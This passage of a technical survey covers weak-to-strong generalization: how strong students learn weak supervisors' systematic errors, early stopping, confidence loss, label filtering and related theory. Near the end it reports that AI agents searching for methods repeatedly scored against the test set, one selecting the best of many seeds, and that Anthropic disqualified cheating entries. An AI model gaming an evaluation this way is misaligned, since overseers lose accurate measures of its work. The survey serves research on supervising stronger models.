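To isolate this effect, Burns and colleagues made several sets of weak labels for the same language tasks. They started from the true labels and flipped as many as a real weak supervisor gets wrong, so every set was equally accurate. The sets differed only in which labels they flipped:

- the labels of random examples
- the labels of the longest prompts
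- the labels of the shortest prompts
- the labels on which the strong ceiling model was least confident
- the labels that the ceiling model got right with the most confidence

PGR varied widely between these sets, so a supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much its student will gain.

Burns and colleagues also tracked how often the student agreed with its labels during training on three datasets. When the labels came from a real weak model, the student often improved for a while and then began to learn the errors. When the labels on the longest prompts were flipped, it learned the errors much faster. When labels were flipped at random, it often kept improving throughout training.

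Flipping the labels of the longest prompts creates a supervisor that follows a simple rule of answering short questions correctly and long ones incorrectly. A capable pretrained student can probably already represent the right answer and the prompt's length, so it only has to combine them, and every flipped label pushes it toward the same combination.

When the supervisor's errors are purely random, training to the end can work best. In one regime of the solvable model that Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed, the error on new inputs keeps falling until the trained model has fitted every training label, including the random ones. At the other extreme, if the student learns an error at the same rate as the task, no stopping time lets it learn the task without the error. Early stopping is most useful between these extremes, when the student learns the errors later than the task.

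### A student that can reproduce its supervisor exactly

In another test, Burns and colleagues made sure that the student could copy its supervisor perfectly.

1. They recorded the internal activations of a medium-sized model from the GPT-4 family on SciQ, a dataset of science questions.
2. The supervisor was a linear classifier that used only the first k activations. It trained on 10,000 examples with true labels.
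3. The supervisor gave yes-or-no labels to 13,000 other examples.
4. The student was a linear classifier that used more of the same activations and trained on those labels.

The student can match its supervisor exactly by giving the extra activations a weight of zero. It gained little over the supervisor, and it agreed with the supervisor's labels much more often than those labels were correct. Agreement was still below 100%, probably because the training data were limited and the training method slightly penalized large weights.

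Burns and colleagues then replaced the supervisor's labels with true labels, flipping some at random to match the supervisor's accuracy. This time, the student became substantially more accurate than its labels.

A third version combined systematic and random errors. The supervisor used 300 activations, and Burns and colleagues randomly flipped some of its labels. The student, which used all the activations, filtered out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, and ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

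These classifiers trained without early stopping, so the results show which errors a student ends up with but not when it learns them.

### The weak label in the prompt

In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt, giving the supervisor's answer as an opinion and asking what the student thought. The student could then fit its training labels just by repeating that answer.

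| | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | about 0.2 (20%) | 0.002 (0.2%) |
| Fine-tuning with the confidence loss | about 0.8 (80%) | 0.046 (4.6%) |

The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but its results varied so much (±0.108) that the average is not clearly above zero.

If a model pretrained on human text can predict what a person would answer, it can access that answer almost as easily as if the answer were in the prompt. Burns and colleagues conjecture that if two strong models are equally good at a task, the one better at imitating its supervisor will gain less from weak labels.

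The comparison exaggerates the problem in one respect, because the prompt contained the supervisor's exact answer, while a model can predict a human rater's answer only some of the time. Some human mistakes are slips that can't be predicted from the question, and a student should filter those out like the random flips in the linear test. Misconceptions that many people share are easier to predict. By analogy with the third linear test, a student that trains for long enough might end up about as accurate as a person who never slips but keeps every misconception.

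### How quickly networks learn human labelling errors

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared human and artificial labeling errors in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid online workers to label the training images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, whose true labels are known. They then created artificial errors on randomly chosen images, matching the workers' rates of confusion between classes. For example, trucks were mislabeled as cars as often as in the workers' labels.

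An ordinary 34-layer network was less accurate when it trained on the human labels:

| Label set | Wrong labels | Accuracy with human errors | Accuracy with artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, majority vote of three workers | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10, one worker per image | 17% | 85.0% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10, a wrong label wherever any worker gave one | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| CIFAR-100, one worker per image | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |

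Wei and colleagues also counted the training images on which the network was more than 95% confident in its prediction. It became this confident in wrong labels more easily when the errors were human. People tend to mislabel ambiguous or misleading images, so their errors depend on what an image shows. When the group sorted each class into five clusters of similar images, the workers' errors differed between clusters.

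On CIFAR-100, though, five of the 11 training methods did slightly better with human errors than with artificial ones. On CIFAR-10, the 2020 method that pulls a network toward its own earlier predictions also did better with human errors, by 0.5 to 1.6 points. That method works only if the early predictions are mostly right, so the network probably still learned much of the task before it learned the human errors.

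*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) estimates Feldman's memorization score for the wrong labels in the CIFAR-10 set. More of the artificial errors than of the human ones had low scores. A low score normally means that the network could learn the label from other examples, so this result at first seems to contradict the idea that human errors follow learnable patterns.

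But a low score can also mean that the network doesn't predict the wrong label even when it trains on that example. The network predicted few of the artificial errors both with and without training on them, so many of their low scores probably come from errors that it ignored. This fits the finding that artificial errors are easier to resist.

### Real labelling errors in language models

*NoiseBench*, the name-finding benchmark, provides the closest language-model evidence. It covers 5,885 sentences of news text, with six sets of labels containing real errors from experts, crowd workers, automatic rules and databases, and GPT-3.5. *NoiseBench* fine-tuned a large multilingual language model on each set for 100 epochs. After each epoch, it scored the model's predictions on the training sentences against both the training labels and the true ones.

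When the errors were artificial, the model matched the true labels better than its training labels during the early epochs, but when the errors were real, it matched its training labels better throughout training. The same happened with a smaller model and a randomly initialized one, so pretraining was not the cause.

This left very little for early stopping to gain. The F1 scores below are averages over the six sets, except in the last row:

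| Training method | F1 score |
|---|---|
| All sentences, 10 epochs | 74.4 |
| All sentences, best epoch according to true test labels | 75.1 |
| Only the sentences whose labels are all correct | 84.7 |
| All sentences with true labels | 94.0 |

Even stopping at the best epoch closed less than 4% of the gap to training on true labels. With labels from GPT-3.5, the score rose only from 62.6 to 63.6. The model was scored only once per epoch, so a peak within the first epoch would be missed, but the curves show no sign that the model learned the true labels first.

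On OpenAI's language tasks, using ground-truth labels to stop training before the strong student learned more of the weak model's errors raised PGR by 15 points. Early stopping can therefore work better on labels from a smaller model than *NoiseBench* suggests, although the two studies also differ in their tasks and label accuracies.

### Shortcuts that the supervisor learned from unbalanced data

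Some systematic errors come from spurious correlations, features that usually accompany an answer but do not determine it. Cows often stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak image classifier may rely on the background and fail on a cow in the desert. The central variable in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) is the share of these unusual examples, called the minority group, in each training stage.

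Let ℓ be the minority share in the supervisor's training data, u the share in the data that it labels for the student, and t the share in the test data. Take a student whose features describe the background in a completely different way from the supervisor's. With very many weak labels, the two errors are proportional to

supervisor error: p + (t − ℓ)² × D

student error: 1 + (u − ℓ)² × D

Here D measures how far apart the two groups are in the supervisor's features, and p is 1 plus the number of background features the supervisor uses. If u equals ℓ, the second term of the student's error is zero and the student always outperforms the supervisor.

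Suppose instead that ℓ is 0.4, u is 0.1 and t is 0.5. The supervisor's error is then p + 0.01D and the student's is 1 + 0.09D, so the student does worse than its supervisor when D is greater than 12.5 × (p − 1). More weak labels can't change this. The theory describes training to completion, so it doesn't show whether stopping early would prevent this.

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the prediction on four image benchmarks, with supervisor-student pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models. When the supervisor had trained on balanced data, the student gained more as its own data became more balanced. When the supervisor had trained on data with few or no minority examples, the student gained most from data that were equally unbalanced, and less as the minority share rose toward half. The added minority examples were ones the supervisor tended to get wrong, although balanced data are usually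 better for training.

They also propose a remedy that needs no information about which group an example belongs to. After ordinary weak-to-strong training, the student trains again on only the examples where it is most confident. The second round uses a loss that penalizes confident disagreement with a label less heavily than cross-entropy does:

loss = (1 − p^q) / q

In this formula, p is the probability that the student assigns to the weak label, and q is a setting between 0 and 1. The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on a dataset of faces to 11.7% on a dataset of objects shown against misleading backgrounds. On a bird dataset, accuracy on the worst-performing group improved by 21.1%.

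When the supervisor was biased and the student's data were balanced, part of the filter's benefit came from discarding minority examples, which the student was less confident about. This made the student's data more like the supervisor's. Accuracy on the worst group still rose in these benchmarks, but such a filter can also discard unusual examples that the supervisor labelled correctly.

### Rare and difficult patterns that an early stop leaves out

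Stopping early carries a similar risk, because a stop that keeps out the supervisor's errors can also keep out parts of the task that take longer to learn. Li and Cai give a formula for linear students that contains both costs. Let f be the truth, e the supervisor's error and T the operation that turns a set of labels into the student's predictions at a fixed stopping time. Then

student error = ‖f − Tf‖² + ‖Te‖² − 2⟨Te, f − Tf⟩

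The first term is the part of the truth that the student hasn't learned, and the second is the part of the supervisor's error that it has learned. Stopping earlier usually makes the first term larger and the second smaller. The third term measures how much the supervisor's errors fill in what the student is missing.

Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, work out a case in which avoiding one of the two harms means accepting the other. The task has a simple main pattern and a small, more complex one that the student learns much later. The inputs have d dimensions, and the complex pattern makes up a share of the task proportional to 1/d⁵. The supervisor is a network with d⁵ units, large enough to learn both patterns, and its error is on the order of 1/d³.

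If either pattern were the whole task, a well-timed stop would reduce the student's error to the square of its supervisor's. For the main pattern, that is about 1/d⁶. With both patterns, the best possible error is about 1/d⁵:

- **An early stop** leaves out the complex pattern, which costs about 1/d⁵.
- **A later stop** includes it, but by then the student has also copied errors of about 1/d⁵ on the main pattern.

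If d were 10 and the constants were all 1, the student's error would be ten times as large as if the main pattern were the whole task. The student would still do much better than its supervisor. In a second example, the supervisor is too small to learn the complex pattern, and no stopping time reduces its error by more than a constant factor. These results rely on an approximation that closely matches the simulations but which Oliveira and Paquette have not fully proved.

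Average accuracy can hide this cost. Here is an invented student and 1,000 test questions, of which the supervisor answers 880 correctly:

| | Ordinary questions (800) | Questions the supervisor gets wrong (120) | Difficult questions the supervisor gets right (80) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 100 | 760 right | 96 right | 40 right | 89.6% |
| Step 300 | 776 right | 24 right | 72 right | 87.2% |

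Step 100 is the better stopping point on average, but at that step the student does no better than chance on the difficult yes-or-no questions. If the student is a safety classifier and those questions include the rare cases of dangerous code, the later checkpoint might be the safer choice.

Methods that filter out suspicious labels have the same problem. Pan, Wei and colleagues (*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, 2025) point out that some correctly labelled images are so hard to learn that their loss early in training is as high as that of mislabelled ones. A strict loss threshold therefore removes many difficult but correct examples, while a loose one keeps many errors. *Late Stopping* (2023) trains for longer before deciding which examples to remove, and reports that this helps to keep the difficult ones.

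Performance on difficult cases can also suffer when every label is correct. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on only the easier chess puzzles, using their true solutions. They judged difficulty by Elo rating, which is based on how often human players solve each puzzle. The models' average accuracy on the test puzzles improved, but on the hardest ones, rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

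### Signs in the training curves

Several of these failures produce different curves during training. The most useful curves are the student's agreement with the weak labels it trains on, its agreement with held-out weak labels, and its accuracy on a small set of true labels if the developer has one. The developer should measure all three before the first training step and often during the first epoch.

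| What is happening | Agreement with weak labels | Accuracy on true labels |
|---|---|---|
| The student learns systematic errors as early as the task | Training and held-out agreement rise together and soon exceed the supervisor's accuracy | Never gets far above the supervisor, or peaks at one of the first checks |
| The student learns systematic errors after the task | Held-out agreement keeps rising after accuracy has peaked | Rises above the supervisor, then falls |
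| The student memorizes individual wrong labels | Training agreement keeps rising while held-out agreement levels off or falls | Levels off or falls, usually after the first epoch |
| The errors are mostly random and the student ignores them | Held-out agreement stays below the supervisor's accuracy | Still rising or level at the end, so stopping early gains nothing |
| The stop comes before the student learns rare or difficult patterns | Training loss is still falling on a small group of examples | Good on average, but close to chance on some types of question |

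If accuracy peaks at the first check, the real peak may have come earlier, and checking more often or lowering the learning rate may reveal a useful stopping point. If accuracy on a few types of question is still improving at the chosen stop, the developer can train a little longer and see whether the gain on those types outweighs the loss on others. Average accuracy can also stay flat for a long time before it rises, as in grokking, so a flat curve doesn't prove that the student has finished learning.

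A control run can separate random errors from systematic ones more clearly. On a similar practice task with known answers, the developer trains one student on the supervisor's labels and another on true labels, with as many flipped at random as the supervisor got wrong. If the first student agrees with the supervisor on held-out examples more often than the supervisor is correct, while the second keeps improving, the supervisor's errors are predictable. Burns and colleagues made this comparison with their synthetic labels, and it requires true labels only for the practice task.

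Tracking a network's predictions on individual examples during training can help to tell difficult examples from mislabelled ones. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* (2026) compares these predictions with the given labels. Throughout training, the two mostly agree for easy, correctly labelled images, agree only some of the time for difficult but correctly labelled images, and mostly disagree for mislabelled images. The network's uncertainty about an image does not reliably separate the last two groups.

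This test detects only the errors that a network is slow to learn. When a student quickly learns its supervisor's systematic errors, its predictions agree with the wrong labels almost from the start, so the mislabelled examples look like easy, correctly labelled ones.

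## Alternatives to stopping early, and methods that combine with it

Choosing a stopping point without true labels is hard, so a developer may prefer not to depend on one. In several theoretical analyses, students trained to completion still beat their supervisors. Other researchers have changed the loss or the weak labels so that long training does less harm.

### Students that cannot represent every error

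Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student that keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only a simple function on top of them. From the set of functions available to it, the student picks the one that matches the supervisor best. They proved that

student error ≤ supervisor error − misfit

where the misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's predictions and the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 5 and the misfit is 2, the student's error is at most 3.

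The proof is geometric. The trained student is the closest point in its set to the supervisor. If the truth also lies in the set, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. By Pythagoras, the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the student to the truth plus the squared distance from the student to the supervisor.

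The theorem requires that the loss is squared error, the student's set contains the truth, the set is convex (it includes every blend of any two of its functions), and there are enough weak labels to find the exact best match. Linear functions form a convex set, but the functions a whole neural network can compute generally don't. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version for limited data and a student that can only approximate the truth. This version adds error terms, one of which shrinks with the fourth root of the number of weak labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to cross-entropy, and so to classification. It also removed the convexity condition by using blends of several strong models, which adds an error term that vanishes as the number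 of models grows.

Misfit has this meaning only at the end of training, since early in training a student disagrees with its supervisor because it has learned little. A student that can copy its supervisor exactly ends with a misfit of zero, so the theorem guarantees it no gain.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, show that a fully trained student can also win when both models are capable of the task, as long as they rely on different features. Their supervisor's errors come mainly from noise in the n true labels it trained on. Let d_w and d_s be the number of feature directions that the supervisor and the student use, d_o the overlap between them, N the number of weak labels and σ² the variance of the noise. The errors due to noise are

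supervisor: σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × d_w

student: σ² / (n − d_w − 1) × [d_o + (d_s / N) × (d_w − d_o)]

The student inherits all of the weak supervisor's noise in the directions that the two models share. In other directions, the noise acts like random noise for the student, and more weak labels average it out. Dong and colleagues give the example of recognizing a car's brand, where one model uses the logo and the other uses the car's shape.

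In their simulations, the supervisor used 200 directions and the student 100. With an overlap of 10 and 1,000 weak labels, the formula gives a student error of about 15% of the supervisor's. With an overlap of 90, it is about 51%, and unlimited weak labels would lower it only to 45%.

The advantage depends on noise being the main source of error. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise to about the size of the errors caused by missing features, the student could fail to beat its supervisor. With the larger overlap, it beat the supervisor but not a copy of itself trained directly on the supervisor's few true labels. The formula also assumes that each model uses only a fixed number of directions. When features taper off gradually, as real ones do, the analysis needs a carefully chosen penalty on large weights.

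### Overfitting that does no harm

In Wu and Sahai's *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2025), the student can represent its supervisor perfectly and fits every weak label, including the wrong ones. As the problem grows, the student's accuracy approaches 100% even though the supervisor's approaches chance.

The student has more features than weak labels, so many sets of weights fit the labels exactly, and training finds the set with the smallest total size. The feature that determines the true answer varies more than most of the others, so small weights can make good use of it. The student fits the rest of the labels with tiny weights on a very large number of minor features, which mostly cancel out on a new input. If λ is the ratio of true signal to this leftover contamination, then

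accuracy = 1/2 + arctan(λ) / π

A ratio of 1 gives 75% accuracy, and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%.

The number of weak labels has to fall within a range. With too few, the signal doesn't exceed the contamination. Wu and Sahai's proof also requires an upper limit, and they expect the student to copy its supervisor once the labels far outnumber the student's features.

### When stopping becomes necessary

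In other analyses, only a limit on training keeps the student from learning the supervisor's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi describe a setting with unlimited weak labels and networks whose first layer stays random. The student outperforms its supervisor there because training ends before it has fully learned the supervisor's error. Moniri and Hassani (2025) state in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that early stopping is essential in that setting when the student is much wider than its supervisor. The possible squaring of the supervisor's error that Oliveira and Paquette analyse also requires stopping at the right time.

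Moniri and Hassani themselves study a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights and acts on a linear model much as a shorter run does. They show that the student's penalty can only make up for one that the supervisor lacked. The best penalty for the supervisor is

λ* = σ² × (number of input dimensions / number of true labels)

With a noise variance of 0.25, 1,000 dimensions and 2,000 true labels, λ* is 0.125. If the supervisor trained with a penalty of 0.125 or more, the student can't outperform it, whatever penalty the student uses. If the supervisor's penalty was smaller and the weak labels outnumber the dimensions, the student outperforms the supervisor with any sufficiently small penalty. With fewer weak labels than dimensions, the student's penalty must fall between two limits, and sometimes no value works.

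This last case differs from Zeinalpour and Najafi's result, where students outperform their supervisors with fewer labels than dimensions and no penalty, because the two analyses assume different data. Moniri and Hassani's inputs vary equally in every direction, so the directions the student fails to learn contain as much signal as any others. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's data, some directions vary far more than others, and the ones the student fails to learn can contain more of the supervisor's noise than of its signal.

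| Setting | Can the student copy its supervisor? | Weak labels | What keeps errors out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited set of functions | No | Ideally unlimited | The student can't represent some errors |
| Different features | No | The more, the better | Noise averages out where the features differ |
| Harmless overfitting | Yes | Enough, but not too many | Errors scatter over many minor features |
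| Ridge penalty | Yes | In proportion to the dimensions | The penalty |
| Very wide student | Yes, or nearly | Unlimited | The stopping time |

A student trained without a penalty becomes a copy of its supervisor if it can represent all the supervisor's errors and has enough labels to determine them. If either condition fails, the student may still outperform its supervisor without stopping early.

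A fine-tuned language model has far more weights than weak labels, like the students whose overfitting is harmless, but its overfitting can still do harm. In the reward-modeling runs of Burns and colleagues, performance declined within one epoch. A model can learn errors that follow a pattern from far fewer labels than it has weights.

Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) and restricting updates to a small number of directions, but found no significant improvement. They suggest that these methods may matter more when the student can fit the weak labels well.

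### The confidence loss

The confidence loss of Burns and colleagues lets the student keep answers that it is sure of when the supervisor disagrees. For a yes-or-no question, the loss is

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f, f_w) + α × CE(f, f̂)

- **f** is the student's probability that the answer is yes.
- **f_w** is the weak label, also a probability.
- **f̂** is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if f is above a threshold t and to 0 otherwise.
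- **CE** is the cross-entropy between a prediction and its target.
- **t** changes from batch to batch so that exactly half of the examples count as yes.
- **α** sets how much the student's own answer counts. It starts at 0 and rises in a straight line over the first 20% of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

The two terms are equivalent to one cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α) × f_w + α × f̂. Suppose the student puts the probability of yes at 0.9, so that f̂ is 1, and the supervisor puts it at 0.1. At the start of training α is 0 and the target is 0.1, which pushes the student toward no. When α reaches 0.5, the target is 0.55, which only just favors yes. When α reaches 0.75, the target is 0.025 + 0.75 = 0.775, and the student still answers yes.

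The loss also protects the student's wrong answers, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with its supervisor. This holds when the student is well ahead of its supervisor, but not when it is still catching up. On the language tasks, smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with ordinary fine-tuning. For the largest student and the smallest supervisor, the loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

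The schedule matters for the same reason. On these tasks, 20% of training is 0.4 epochs, during which the student learns what the task is from the weak labels. If it also learns a systematic error in that time, the loss will reinforce that error from then on.

The threshold assumes that about half of the answers are yes. For unbalanced data, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the proportion from the supervisor's predictions. Balancing made little difference for most models and datasets but helped a lot in a few. Simpler losses that only reward confidence did badly on very unbalanced data.

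A student trained with this loss repeats fewer of the supervisor's errors. This probably explains why, at large gaps, ground-truth stopping beat weak-label stopping by only about 5 points of PGR with the loss, compared with 15 without it. The loss therefore works well with weak-label stopping, at least on the language tasks.

### Training through models of intermediate size

Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, that model labels data for a larger one, and so on. The gap between supervisor and student is small at each step, and students usually kept improving until the end of training when the gap was small. With two intermediate models and 50,000 new puzzles per step, bootstrapping raised PGR on chess, especially for the largest students. It helped only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on reward modeling.

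### Filtering the weak labels

Filtering removes suspect labels before the student sees them. The two-stage method in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* applies to questions with open-ended answers. In its main test, Llama 3 8B Instruct supervised Llama 3 70B on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

1. The supervisor answers each question ten times, and its most frequent answer becomes the weak label. Its confidence is the share of the ten attempts that gave this answer.
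2. The student trains only on questions where the confidence passes a threshold, such as 70%.
3. The trained student answers the discarded questions itself, and a second filter keeps the answers on which it is consistent.
4. A fresh copy of the student's pretrained model trains on both sets together.

| Training data | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| All weak labels | 75.20% | 7% |
| After the first filter | 80.28% | 99% |
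| After both stages | 81.50% | 120% |

These figures imply that the supervisor scores about 74.8% and the strong ceiling is about 80.4%. PGR exceeds 100% because the ceiling is the score of one model trained on the dataset's true answers, and another training method can beat that score. Here the student trained on worked solutions written by models, and it may have learned more from these than it would have from the reference solutions.

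Chance may also contribute to the final lead over the ceiling, which is 1.1 points, or about 15 of the 1,319 test questions. The 81.50% is the best result from four thresholds, but the other three also ended above the ceiling, at 80.7% to 81.2%. When Deepseek 7B Chat supervised Deepseek 67B on the same problems, PGR rose from 51% to 90%, still below the ceiling.

A stricter filter makes the remaining labels more accurate, but past some point it makes the student worse. The supervisor is least consistent on hard questions, so the filter removes those first. On a harder mathematics set with difficulty levels from 1 to 5, raising the threshold cut the average level from 3.48 to 2.66 and the share of questions on counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. The second stage brings many of these questions back with better answers from the student. This stage also needs a filter, because adding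 back all of the student's answers left accuracy unchanged at one threshold and lowered it at the other three.

A supervisor with a fixed misconception gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten, so the filter keeps its systematic errors.

Burns and colleagues had less success with filtering. They kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class on which the supervisor was most confident, which helped when the labels were about 60% accurate but not when accuracy reached 70% to 80%. Their filter discarded far more data, and their language tasks had only two possible answers. Wrong answers to an open-ended problem tend to differ from one another, so in that case agreement between ten attempts is stronger evidence that an answer is right.

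### Methods found by automated research

In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 searched for better weak-to-strong methods. Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat supervised Qwen3-4B-Base, and the main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

Two researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on all the weak labels and training only on the confident ones. Their best PGR was 0.23 (23%). The nine agents reached 0.97 after five more days and 800 combined hours of work, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen and colleagues describe several of the agents' methods:

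- **A two-phase curriculum (PGR 0.68).** The student trains for two epochs on the half of the data where the supervisor is most confident. It then continues for three epochs on all the data at half the learning rate.
- **Data selection (0.75).** The student trains on the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the patterns in its own pretrained representations, with the classes balanced.
- **Corrected labels (0.78).** The method estimates how often the supervisor errs on each kind of example and combines this with the untrained student's own answers to produce new labels. After one round of training, it corrects the labels again using the trained student and trains once more.
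- **A consistency search (0.93).** After one pass over weighted training data, the method makes small random changes to the student's weights and moves toward those that make its answers more confident and consistent. A consistent student reverses its preference when the two replies swap places. The final prediction combines 16 such students.

The curriculum keeps every example, so it doesn't lose the hard questions the way a filter does. The second phase lasts three epochs but moves the weights only about as far as one and a half epochs at the full learning rate would. This limits how much the student can fit the less reliable labels.

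The consistency search gives some support to judging a student by its consistency, although adding consistency as an extra loss term had not helped Burns and colleagues. The search measures consistency on 200 unlabelled training examples, so a developer could compute the same score for ordinary checkpoints.

These PGRs are probably too high for the same reason as those from ground-truth stopping. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set became a validation set. In an extreme case, an agent trained with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best and used it to train the next generation. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified entries that involved cheating.

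Results on other tasks are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods to new datasets, changing only their settings. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics answers and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code, because it relies on the student's answers before training, which are much weaker for code.

Wen and colleagues also tried the label-correction method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, again to predict which replies people find helpful. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They attribute the small gain to the untrained model's weak preferences between replies, which gave the method little to correct the labels with. They asked the model only for a one-token choice between A and B, and suspect that letting it reason first might work better.

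### What each method requires

| Method | True labels for the student's task | Class balance | Extra training | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth stopping | Needed to score checkpoints | Not needed | None | About 15 points of PGR on OpenAI's language tasks |
| Weak-label stopping | None | Not needed | None | About 5 points on the same tasks |
| Confidence loss | None | Known or estimated | None | PGR from 25% to nearly 80% at the largest gap |
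| Bootstrapping | None | Not needed | One run per intermediate model | Clear gains on chess only |
| Two-stage filtering | None | Not needed | One run, plus repeated answers to each question | PGR from 7% to 120% on GSM8K |
| Two-phase curriculum | None | Not needed | None | PGR of 68% on chat preferences |
| Label correction | None | Not needed | One run, plus the untrained student's answers | 78% on chat preferences, no clear gain in production |
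| Consistency search | None | Built in by swapping the replies | 16 students, each with its own search | 93% on chat preferences |

The results come from different models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The confidence loss and the curriculum take the least compute to try, because each needs only one training run. Both can be combined with weak-label stopping, but published figures for how much stopping still helps exist only for the confidence loss.

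Most of the entries under "true labels" understate how much the methods rely on them. The filter's best threshold varies widely between tasks, the agents received a score from true labels after every submission, and Burns and colleagues also used true labels while developing their methods. Without true labels, a developer would have to reuse those settings from a task with known answers, which carries the same risk as reusing a training length.
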